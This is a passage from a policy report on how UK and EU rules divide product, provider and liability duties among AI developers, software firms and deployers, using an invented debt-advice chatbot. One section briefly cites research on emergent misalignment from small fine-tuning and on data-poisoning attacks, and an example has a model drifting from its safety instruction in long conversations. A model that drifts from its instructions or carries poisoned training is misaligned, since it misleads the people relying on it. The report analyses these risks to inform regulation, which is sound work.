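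A lender may also want to keep its complaint numbers from a supplier that works for its competitors. A trade body could collect the reports from all the lenders and tell the software firm only the total for each fault. In the example, the software firm would see 80 similar complaints where each lender had seen about ten. The FCA already sees a role for trade bodies in designing templates, and the same body could define the categories so that lenders do not record the same wrong balance differently, one as "customer error" and another as "system fault".

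Firms that choose a no-retention contract need to keep some records of their own. Otherwise nobody in the chain can check past outputs, as happened when Nabla deleted the recordings behind its medical transcripts. The lender in the example could keep the conversations for a few months, with strict limits on who may read them, and then delete them. That would be long enough to find the 990 customers who never complained and send them the correct balance.

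## When several firms shape the product

Two firms contributed to the wrong balances. The developer changed the model, and the software firm's instructions did not make the new version ask about recent payments. In finance, the manufacturer has the heaviest product duties, so when several firms shape a product, regulators have to decide which are manufacturers and how much each must do.

### When a broker becomes a manufacturer

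A UK insurance intermediary, such as a broker, is normally a distributor, but it becomes a manufacturer if it has a decision-making role in designing and developing a policy. Under the rules the FCA applied in its 2024 review, an intermediary has such a role if it decides the policy's essential features itself and the insurer does not substantially change them. These features include the cover, price, costs, risk, target market, and compensation and guarantee rights.

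Suppose a broker wants to sell a policy to dog walkers. It decides to cover lost house keys and injured dogs, sets the price at £90 a year, and limits the policy to self-employed people who walk no more than six dogs at once. If the insurer agrees to carry the risk on those terms, the broker is a manufacturer. The broker would be a distributor if it had only told the insurer that dog walkers keep asking for such a policy, and left the insurer to work out the cover and price.

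The software firm in the running example is a manufacturer under this test. It decided that the assistant would rank household debts under one country's law, and the developer did not change that decision. The lender would also be a manufacturer if it had commissioned the assistant and specified what it should do.

### Policies with two makers

The FCA found that many insurers and intermediaries did not fully understand the test. Some intermediaries told the FCA that they were co-manufacturers (firms that make a product together) when it was not clear that they were.

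Many firms that did share the work had no agreement on who would do what, and showed the FCA their general terms of business instead. Such terms can serve as the agreement, but these often contained none of the required provisions. In some cases, two intermediaries had an agreement with each other that left out the insurer. It was then often unclear which firm was responsible for identifying the target market and which for assessing fair value, so each could assume that another had done the work.

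In several arrangements, the insurer had authorised an intermediary to act on its behalf, and the intermediary led the design, pricing, distribution strategy and reviews. Most of these insurers could not show how they had met their own duties. Some relied entirely on the intermediary's work, and all the documents they gave the FCA, including minutes of meetings, came from the intermediary. Nothing showed that the insurer's own board had considered the product. Most insurers that delegated work had no evidence that they could properly see how the product was performing.

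As the rules stood in August 2024, the insurer was always one of the manufacturers and could not hand full responsibility to anyone else. Each manufacturer had to approve the product through its own process. Although this duplicates some work, and an insurer might see little point in checking a specialist's work, a second firm with its own data may notice poor value that a broker earning commission on every sale has a reason to overlook.

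Some firms did this well, with agreements that explained how they would decide on the target market together. Some also covered when the firms would compensate customers or stop trading with each other, or provided for regular meetings of all the manufacturers to discuss the product's performance. Each manufacturer had minutes showing that its own board and senior managers had approved the results of the product reviews.

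A lender that puts its name on an assistant designed by a software firm could easily end up like the weaker insurers. If a supervisor asked how the lender knew the assistant was safe for people facing eviction, the lender might have only the software firm's test report to show.

### Principal and secondary manufacturers

In its 2026 consultation paper, the FCA proposes a less equal division of duties for products under the Consumer Duty. A firm with substantive control over a product's design or operation would be a principal manufacturer. Any other firm that helps make the product would be a secondary manufacturer, with lighter duties. The FCA does not expect the change to affect firms under the insurance rules described above.

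The draft rules list five signs of substantive control. The table applies them to the debt-advice assistant, although the FCA wrote them for financial firms.

| Sign of substantive control | Developer | Software firm | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on core aspects of the design or operation | Partly, because it trained the model, but not for debt advice | Yes | Only if it wrote the specification |
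| Set out to bring the different contributions together | No | Yes, if the assistant was its idea | Yes, if it commissioned the assistant |
| Coordinates the other manufacturers | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Can decide or veto core aspects, and has the expertise to do so | Can change the model, but may not know that the assistant exists | Yes | Can refuse to offer the assistant, but may be unable to judge its design |
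| Presents itself as a main provider | No | Yes, if the assistant carries its name | Yes, if the assistant carries the lender's name |

The software firm is clearly a principal manufacturer. The lender could be another, since a product can have more than one. The developer shows only one of the signs, and only in part, so it would be a secondary manufacturer at most.

A secondary manufacturer would have to consider how its contribution affects the product and its price, but would not have to go through the full product approval process or value assessment. It would have to take reasonable care that its contribution does not create a material risk of foreseeable harm, poor value or a product that fails to meet its target customers' needs. It would also have to give the principal manufacturer any information that the principal manufacturer requested and reasonably needed for its own duties.

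The principal manufacturer would have to ensure that a written agreement sets out each firm's role. The agreement must truthfully reflect what the firms do, and the division of roles must be reasonable given their resources, capabilities and expertise. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not use its standard terms to make a three-person software firm responsible for checking whether the model can help someone build a chemical weapon. The agreement could be part of a wider contract, so the developer would not have to negotiate a separate document with every customer.

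The FCA expects a firm that pays another to do manufacturing work to remain the principal or only manufacturer in most cases, because contractors do not typically control the design. Under this approach, a lender that orders an assistant to its own specification could not avoid the role by arguing that a software firm wrote the code.

In one FCA example, a wealth manager builds a ready-made portfolio for financial advisers to recommend. The wealth manager decides the target market, the mix of assets and the charges, so it is the principal manufacturer. The portfolio includes a fund whose manager had no say in the portfolio and no arrangement with the wealth manager about it. That fund manager has duties for its own fund but none for the portfolio. Another fund manager advises on the portfolio's overall structure and on how to use its fund within it, which makes it a secondary manufacturer.

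In another example, a firm that makes structured products asks a supplier to develop an option for one of them. The firm controls the finished product and is its principal manufacturer. The supplier is a secondary manufacturer because it tailors the option to that product. It must design an option that offers fair value. The FCA also expects it to provide accurate information on request, such as how the option would behave in different market conditions, because the structured-product firm needs that information for its own tests.

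### Components that carry no duties

The FCA's draft would exclude from the Duty a firm whose investment becomes part of someone else's product, if the two have no arrangement and the firm has not tailored the investment. This would exclude the fund manager with no say in the portfolio.

The draft also excludes some suppliers that do have an arrangement with the manufacturer. A firm is excluded if it supplies derivatives, such as options, on general commercial terms without tailoring them to the product, provided the manufacturer uses them to hedge its own risk or to meet the investment aims of certain insurance and pension products. A firm is also excluded if it supplies derivatives on terms that the manufacturer specifically requested, without having had significant input itself.

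That last exclusion is in tension with the structured-product example, in which the supplier also follows the manufacturer's specification but still has duties. The difference seems to be how much of the design work the supplier does. A bank that develops a new option decides some of what investors will receive, unlike a bank that sells exactly the option a customer described.

Even if no exclusion applies, a firm falls outside the Duty if it can show that its role is too limited or remote to materially influence what happens to customers. Because the firm has to prove this, a supplier that is unsure whether it qualifies has a reason to find out what its component does in the finished product.

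### When a downstream firm becomes the provider of an AI system

The EU's AI Act can also move duties from one firm to another, but the move usually depends on a specific event and not on who controls the design. Under Article 25, in the version published by the AI Act Service Desk, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

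- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The firms can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

None of this affects the assistant while it only explains which debts to pay first. But if the software firm sold a version that judged creditworthiness, and the lender put its own name on it, the lender could become the provider without changing anything else. The FCA's draft also considers how a firm presents itself to the public, but only as one of five signs of control.

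A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or change the purpose the provider assessed it for. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

Schnurr uses a retailer's recruitment tool to show how hard this is to apply. The retailer might use the vendor's settings to change how the tool scores candidates and lower the shortlist cut-off. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Either change could affect who gets an interview, but whether it counts as substantial depends largely on what the vendor covered in its first assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to make that assessment broad, much as fund managers have a reason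 to define a broad target market.

The rule can also miss a change that matters. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects several high-risk systems from different vendors. One gives each patient a risk score before surgery, and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The first vendor releases an update that it had planned for in its assessment, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second vendor had tested its alarm system with the old scores, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed that system. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

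The FCA's signs of control would at least draw attention to the hospital, which combined the systems. But the hospital may be unable to tell whether an update to one system will disrupt another, so it would need both vendors to warn it of updates and help with the tests.

### The one-third threshold for models

Article 25's rules on changing roles apply to AI systems, while the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover firms that modify a general-purpose model itself. Under the guidelines, a downstream firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

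The computing power needed to train a model is usually proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of training data. If the software firm further trains all of an existing model, the number of parameters stays the same, so the firm only has to compare the amounts of data used in the original and further training.

Suppose the developer trained its model on 10 trillion tokens. The software firm wants to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It has 20,000 past debt-advice conversations of 1,500 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total.

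| Further training | Amount of text | Share of original computing power | Is the firm above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the 20,000 conversations | 30 million tokens | 0.0003% | No |
| One pass through a large legal library | 10 billion tokens | 0.1% | No |
| A major retraining | 4 trillion tokens | 40% | Yes |

If the original training took 6 × 10^24 calculations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24. Training on the debt-advice conversations would take only about 1.8 × 10^19. The software firm would need more than 2.2 billion conversations of the same length to cross the threshold.

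If a firm does not know how much computing power the developer used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A developer's secrecy can therefore lower the threshold for its customers. If the developer used 5 × 10^26 calculations, a customer that knew this would reach the threshold at about 1.7 × 10^26, while a customer that did not know would reach it at about 3.3 × 10^24, a fiftieth of that amount.

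The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently exceed its threshold, which it describes as forward-looking. The threshold is only indicative in its guidelines, so a smaller modification with large effects could still count as significant. But its *General FAQ* says that firms become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the threshold. A software firm would probably rely on the simpler rule in the FAQ.

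The threshold applies only to downstream firms. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that a model remains the same model when its original developer trains it further, however much computing power the training uses. It is less clear who has modified the model when a customer supplies the examples but the training runs on the developer's servers. The European Commission would decide this case by case and suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor.

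A firm that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the firm must notify the European Commission and meet the safety duties for such models. The Commission argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

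Some lawyers think a firm could become a model's provider without training it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the rule on names in Article 25 should apply to models by analogy. In their view, a firm called Prompt Company that offers its staff "PromptCompany-GPT" would be the provider of the model, but could avoid this by naming the product "UnicornGPT". By contrast, if a company sells a chatbot under its own brand after modest fine-tuning, CMS treats it as the provider of the system only. CMS's view fits the Commission's guidelines better, since a new name does not change what the model can do.

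### Small changes with large effects

The threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of training is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which minimal fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment, a marked and unexpected worsening of a model's behaviour. They also cite attacks in which someone plants a small amount of harmful material in the training data. They ran no experiments of their own and do not estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects, but one such case is enough to show that a small modification can be unsafe.

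In the running example, the 20,000 conversations might come from a team that always agreed with customers and never told them a plan would fail. Training on these conversations might make the assistant friendlier and also more willing to approve a plan to skip the rent. The software firm's training would fall below the threshold by a factor of more than 100,000, so the firm would not become the provider of the modified model. The developer would have tested only the original model.

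Hacker and Holweg describe a more extreme gap. A firm takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. If the firm does not count as a model provider, nobody has to carry out the safety evaluations the Act requires for such models.

Hacker and Holweg propose a two-part test called compute and consequence scanning, which keeps the one-third threshold and adds a structured assessment of what could go wrong. A firm becomes a provider if it crosses the threshold, or if it stays below but the assessment finds major risks from the modification. In either case, extensive evidence to the contrary could rebut the result. Hacker and Holweg reject the alternative of treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests prove otherwise, because they consider it too heavy a burden for many downstream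 firms.

The assessment also covers changes that involve no training. A firm would usually not become the provider of a model by connecting it to an ordinary company archive, but it might by connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency. Giving the model ordinary instructions would not make the firm its provider either, but instructing it to produce hate speech could.

This would catch dangerous changes that the threshold does not cover, but it follows from the paper's own evidence that a firm may miss unexpected changes in behaviour if it only thinks about the likely consequences. Hacker and Holweg consider fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally unproblematic, but even a firm that has read every document in its training set has to run the fine-tuned model to find out how it behaves. The firm doing the assessment also has a reason to find nothing, because finding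 a major risk would bring it new legal duties.

They also recommend that developers test the original model in a general setting, that downstream firms test the modified one in its intended setting, and that somebody keep a copy of the original for comparison. The software firm could then run the same 300 questions through both versions. If only the fine-tuned version gives answers in favor of skipping the rent, the fault probably came from the fine-tuning.

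The software firm could be required to run that comparison without becoming a model provider. EU law currently makes the change of role nearly all or nothing. A firm has no duties as a model provider until it crosses the threshold, but if it crosses by modifying a model with systemic risk, it takes on duties written for the largest developers. The FCA's treatment of secondary manufacturers is a useful middle position, because a firm answers for the risks its own contribution creates without taking on all the other duties.

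### Is a general model just a component?

If a regulator extended the FCA's exclusion for untailored derivatives to AI models, the developer in the running example would have no duties for the debt-advice assistant, because it sells the same model to everyone on the same terms. This would be so even though the wrong advice about the rent began with a fault in its model. If the developer had instead worked with the software firm to adapt the model for debt advice, it would be a secondary manufacturer and would have duties. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid working on their customers' products and to learn as little about them as possible.

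EU law does not give developers this option. If a firm develops a general-purpose model and makes it available to an integrator in the EU, the European Commission treats that firm as the model's provider, whatever the integrator builds. A developer that supplies its model outside the EU can avoid that role by clearly ruling out the model's distribution and use within the EU. If an integrator puts the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the integrator becomes the model's provider.

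There is a reasonable case for an exemption. A firm that buys a standard option can calculate what the option will pay at any share price, and the firm decides which investors should buy the finished product. If the bank that sold the option had to review every product containing it, the review would cost money and probably find nothing that the firm had missed. A model developer with thousands of customers would face an even larger task, and some faults have nothing to do with its model. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated documents and endangers factory workers. Testing the model might miss the problem, because the testers could compare its answers with the same outdated documents.

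But it is safe to attach no duties to the option only because its contract sets out the payout formula, which the bank cannot change after the sale. A model has no such formula, and the developer may replace the model next month. A fault in a popular model can also appear in many products at once, which Hacker and Holweg use to argue for regulating models at the source.

Tailoring is also a misleading measure of a developer's influence. As Hacker and Holweg observe, the more a downstream firm customises a model, the more its changes affect the output. If the software firm adds only a page of instructions, most of the assistant's behaviour still comes from the developer's training. An exemption for untailored models would therefore release developers from responsibility when they have the most influence.

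Treating the developer as a secondary manufacturer would work better. The software firm would still define the target market and approve the assistant. The developer would have to take reasonable care that its model did not create material risks, and give the software firm the information it needed. The FCA's draft ties the first duty to the needs of the product's target market, which a developer often does not know. For a customer it knows nothing about, the developer could meet the duty by testing the model in common set-ups, including long conversations. If it helped the software firm adapt the model for people in debt, it would know who the users would be and should test whether the adapted model still put the rent first.

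## Liability and the incentive to take care

A developer that tests its model in long conversations pays for the tests, but most of the benefit goes to borrowers. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, gives the developer a financial reason to test, because preventing an accident saves it from having to pay compensation. The strength of that incentive depends on how the law and the developer's contracts with deploying firms divide the compensation between them.

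### The cheapest preventer

Lawyers and economists often start from the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea famous in 1970. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI a later version from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law.

The cheapest preventer of a fault can depend on how many firms share it. Suppose the software firm in the running example can deal with the fault in long conversations by ending sessions at 30 messages, which costs it £2,000, and the developer can fix the same fault by retraining the model for £30,000. The software firm seems to be the cheapest preventer when considered alone, but if 200 firms have built chatbots with the same fault, their limits cost £400,000 in total and retraining is far cheaper. A single software firm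 cannot make this comparison because it does not know how many others have the problem.

The principle also works poorly when one firm's care is not enough. In another invented example, the developer can spend £25,000 on better training and the software firm can spend £20,000 on better testing.

| Who takes care | Expected losses to customers | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 |
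| Developer only | £60,000 | £25,000 | £85,000 |
| Software firm only | £50,000 | £20,000 | £70,000 |
| Both | £10,000 | £45,000 | £55,000 |

The software firm's care costs less and prevents more harm, but if the law makes that firm alone liable, the total is £70,000. The developer never pays for losses, so it has no reason to spend £25,000 on care, even though doing so would prevent a further £40,000 of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that when several parties can reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little.

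Splitting the losses equally does not solve this. The developer would then spend £25,000 on care to save only £20,000, half of the £40,000. A better rule would make the developer pay the full £50,000 if it skips the training that a careful developer would do. But a court would have to decide what a careful developer does, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

### When a rule for one firm makes the other careless

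Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a related problem with minimum safety standards. Their model has a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology for a particular use. The game runs as follows:

- A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
- The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
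- The developer builds the technology to some level of safety.
- The specialist sees that level and can add to it.
- The product earns revenue, which rises with its final safety. If either firm has walked away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, the firms choose only how much safety to add, and their profits are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the developer's technology and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. The developer keeps a share δ of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

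Suppose the debt-advice assistant earns £1,000 for each point of safety, which the developer and the software firm split equally. Adding n points costs either firm £10 × n². Each firm adds 25 points and stops there, because the next point would cost it £510 and its share of the extra earnings would be only £500. The assistant reaches 50 points, and each firm makes a profit of £18,750.

Suppose a regulator now requires the finished assistant to reach 40 points but sets no standard for the model. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the software firm will add all 40 points itself as long as it still makes £4,000, which it does. The developer's revenue falls from £25,000 to £20,000, but it saves £6,250, so its profit rises by £1,250. The assistant is less safe than it was without the rule.

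The developer could not have done this before the rule. If it had supplied a model with no safety, the software firm would still have added only 25 points, and both would have earned much less. Under the rule, the developer can count on the software firm to fill most of the gap.

| Minimum standard | Points from developer | Points from software firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Software firm's profit |
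|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | £18,750 | £18,750 |
| 40 for the assistant | 0 | 40 | 40 | £20,000 | £4,000 |
| 60 for the assistant | 5 | 55 | 60 | About £29,700 | £0 |
| 30 for the model | 30 | 25 | 55 | £18,500 | £21,250 |
| 25 for the model, 40 for the assistant | 25 | 25 | 50 | £18,750 | £18,750 |
| 50 for the model, 100 for the assistant | 50 | 50 | 100 | £25,000 | £25,000 |

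A standard for the assistant alone has no effect if it is set below 37.5 points and lowers safety if it is set between 37.5 and 50. Above 50 it raises safety, but the developer can leave the software firm with no profit. In the last row, both firms earn more than they would without rules. They could not reach this outcome on their own, because once the developer had supplied 50 points, the software firm would do best by adding only 25. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, which lets each firm count on the other to do its part.

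#### Which assumptions matter

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some standard for the specialist alone will backfire. They also solved 49,686 versions of the model in which the firms choose performance as well as safety, and again found backfiring when the standard was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

A standard is more likely to lower safety when the developer keeps a larger share of the revenue. With the numbers above, if the developer keeps a fifth, only standards between 45 and 50 lower safety. If it keeps four-fifths, any standard between about 30 and 50 does. The risk is also greater when the software firm is bad at safety. If safety costs that firm four times as much and the two firms share revenue equally, the assistant reaches about 31 points without a rule, and a standard of 20 lowers that to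 20.

The timing of the deal matters more. If the firms can choose the split with the largest joint profit after the regulator announces a standard of 40, they will cut the developer's share to just under 40 percent. The developer then gains by doing its part, and the assistant's safety stays at 50. Laufer and colleagues' worked example allows this bargaining but sets the standard at 49, and safety falls only from 50 to 49. A small software firm that buys access on a developer's standard terms cannot renegotiate its share, so the larger drop may be more realistic in its case.

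*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a different model, in which one provider sells access to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. A standard for the firms' products either raises safety or has no effect, so it does not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper's result to that paper's simplified costs and its lack of detail on competition and bargaining.

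The two models also differ in how downstream firms behave without any rule. In Tsoy's model, each firm has a target level of safety and makes up for whatever the provider leaves undone, so a weak standard gives the provider no extra help. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, and only the standard makes it do more. Neither paper has evidence on how software firms respond when a new version of an AI model is less safe, which would help show which account is closer to reality.

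Both papers assume that the downstream firm knows how safe the model is. The software firm in the running example did not know about the fault in long conversations, so it could not have made up for it under any standard.

Tsoy's results still give a reason to regulate developers. A developer's safety work benefits every firm that uses its model, but the developer captures only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little in safety. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement.

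This reasoning suggests that the EU chose the safer starting point by regulating model developers first. The UK's Consumer Duty binds the lender but not the developer, and in Laufer and colleagues' model that arrangement backfires if the standard is too low.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes both the manufacturer of a product and the manufacturers of its components liable, even if they were not careless. It covers products, including software, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, and some are late. Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

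The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the version lawmakers prepared for adoption, covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damage, so the directive would do little for the borrower who paid her credit card before her rent. National laws on contracts and negligence may still help her.

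Suppose a firm builds a home-repair assistant on another company's general-purpose model and instructs it never to guide users through work on gas pipes. A retailer offers the assistant in its app. After 40 messages, the model stops following the instruction, and a fire causes €30,000 of damage to someone's kitchen.

| Firm | When it is liable | How it might avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm, as manufacturer | The assistant is defective, even if the fault came from a component it chose to integrate | Prove that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect |
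| Developer, as maker of a component | The model is defective and made the assistant defective | Prove the same, or that the defect comes from the assistant's design or the software firm's instructions |
| Retailer, as distributor | The injured person cannot identify a liable firm in the EU, and the retailer does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request | Give her the name |

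A retailer that puts its own name on the assistant counts as a manufacturer. So does a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market, unless the defect is in a part the modification did not affect.

The homeowner has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the firm proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the firm fails to disclose relevant evidence when required. If both the software firm and the developer are liable, she can claim the whole €30,000 from either.

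The developer's defence about the assistant's design would be stronger if it had published a tested limit of 30 messages and the software firm had ignored it. But under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a long list of faults would not excuse a defective model. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that a developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from a customer's use of the model, unless it failed to warn of limitations it knew about.

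A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by a software update within its control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. This exception suits AI models, because developers keep changing them.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If the software firm had built its assistant on such a model, the firm, not the model's creators, would be liable for the model's faults. The firm therefore has good reason to test any such model it downloads.

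### How contracts move the loss

Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot limit by contract what it owes an injured person. The directive leaves firms' claims against one another mostly to national law, so firms can still agree by contract which of them finally bears much of the loss.

Contracts commonly cap what one firm can recover from the other, often at the fees paid over the previous year. They also commonly include an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the other firm if someone sues it. Suppose the software firm that makes the home-repair assistant pays the developer €5,000 a year, under terms that cap the developer's liability at that amount and require the software firm to indemnify the developer.

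If the homeowner claims €30,000 from the software firm, the firm can recover at most €5,000 from the developer. If she claims from the developer instead, the developer can claim the whole sum from the software firm. Provided a court upholds both clauses and the software firm can pay, the developer bears little or none of the loss, although the fault was in its model. It then has almost as little reason to prevent the next fire as if the law had exempted it from liability.

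The directive makes one exception to protect small suppliers. If a small business provides a defective software component, the firm that integrates it can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement. This would help a three-person company that supplies a budget calculator, but not a large model developer.

Shifting the loss can be efficient when both firms understand the risk. A software firm that accepts the loss might demand a lower price and use the savings to test its product. Tsoy finds that the model behaves much the same whether or not the provider is liable for accidents. But the firms in that model negotiate their fees individually and know how safety affects accidents. The software firm in the running example could not demand a lower price for a fault that the developer had not disclosed.

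Firms further down the supply chain have even less influence. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes research on an "accountability horizon", beyond which firms see little of the chain because they deal only with their direct contractual partners. The lender can ask the software firm for an indemnity, but the indemnity is worthless if a large loss bankrupts the software firm. The lender also probably never sees the software firm's contract with the developer.

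Customers may have to accept the loss too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any losses from its AI agent. The directive would not change that, because it does not cover lost money.

### What courts have decided

A deployer can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The passenger had brought his claim only against the airline, so the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier was liable.

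Vendors have less certainty about their liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the applicant proceed with a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. If the agency theory succeeds, a vendor whose software helps to make a decision could share liability with the firm that uses the software.

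The case closest to the developer's position was brought against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after a 14-year-old user died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company to proceed, along with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether a model supplier is liable for the finished product.

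California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, does not involve a downstream firm. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued after several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident, and accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

### Who should bear the duties?

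BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants the law to match each firm's duties to its role. Under the proposal in its *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, developers would answer for how they design and train their models, integrators for what they change, and deployers for how they use the result. BSA argues that this avoids giving firms duties they cannot carry out, and protects consumers better because the firm best placed to deal with a risk must do so. It points out that privacy law already divides duties this way between controllers and processors of personal data.

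This is a sensible way to assign tasks such as testing and monitoring. It is less helpful when two firms' choices combine to cause harm, as they did with the wrong balances. BSA also assumes that developers generally don't know how other companies deploy their tools, although a developer can learn some of this by asking its customers.

Others want developers to bear more of the liability. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new rules. They argued that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and one of them compared a harmful model to a phone charger that explodes. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, also argues for a new European approach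 in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

Opponents answered that Europe already has enough rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the parliament's work on the AI omnibus, pointed to the AI Act. But that law mainly sets duties for firms before and after they release a product, and it does not give the borrower a general right to compensation.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. A deployer would face similar liability if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His idea is much narrower and would not cover bad advice about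 debt.

A third group would regulate only what people do with AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued this in 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, a failed Californian bill on advanced models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted lawmakers to regulate the application. Wang and colleagues also favour rules on uses.

The argument is convincing for debt advice, where somebody has to know which debts matter most under a particular country's law. It is much weaker for faults that appear in thousands of applications, since every software firm would have to discover the same problem. Rules that cover only uses can also backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model. A strict enough standard would avoid that, but to set one, a regulator would have to know how safe the products would have been without it.

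### Commission and payment by use

A firm weighs the liability it might face against what it earns from selling to people its product doesn't suit. A travel agent that keeps £30 from each insurance policy gets the money on the day of the sale, even if the customer could never make a successful claim. AI developers commonly charge other firms for each token the model reads or writes, so they earn a little every time someone uses a product built on the model, whether or not it suits that person.

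The developer earns more from long conversations, because the model usually has to process all the earlier messages again before each reply. If messages average 150 words, the model processes about 60,000 words over a 40-message conversation and about 34,000 over a 30-message one. At £2 per million tokens, the developer would earn about 16p from the first and 9p from the second. The software firm's 30-message limit would cost the developer about 7p for each conversation that would otherwise have reached 40 messages.

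That is a much weaker temptation than £30, and the developer loses future income if a scandal makes the lender withdraw the assistant. In this respect the developer is more like a fund manager, who collects an annual fee for as long as investors stay. But the threat of losing customers encourages care only if customers notice the harm, and borrowers whose balances are slightly wrong may not.

The temptation is greater when a developer has to decide whether to suspend a customer. A small toymaker's account may be worth very little to the developer, but it has much more to lose by suspending a company that spends £10 million a year, especially if that company could move to a rival's model the next day. The developer might accept safety assurances from the larger company that it would not accept from the toymaker.

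Charging a subscription instead of token fees might help somewhat. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests at least as much in safety under a subscription as under token fees, and sometimes more. Token fees make each additional use more expensive, so firms use the AI model less. A subscription also removes the developer's small gain from longer conversations, although the developer still loses the whole fee if it suspends a customer.

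From the end of 2012, the UK dealt with a similar conflict by banning commission on most new investments sold with advice. Banning charges based on use would make less sense for AI, because each answer takes computing power that somebody has to pay for. A developer could instead bar staff whose pay depends on sales from deciding whether to suspend customers.

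## How authorities enforce the division

Barring a developer's sales staff from decisions about suspending customers helps only if someone outside the developer can find out who decided. A firm that neglects a duty saves money immediately, and its customers may not notice for years. Financial law therefore has authorities inspect firms and punish breaches. Authorities can also do their job badly, and the EU has checked how well insurance supervisors do theirs.

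### When supervisors were inspected

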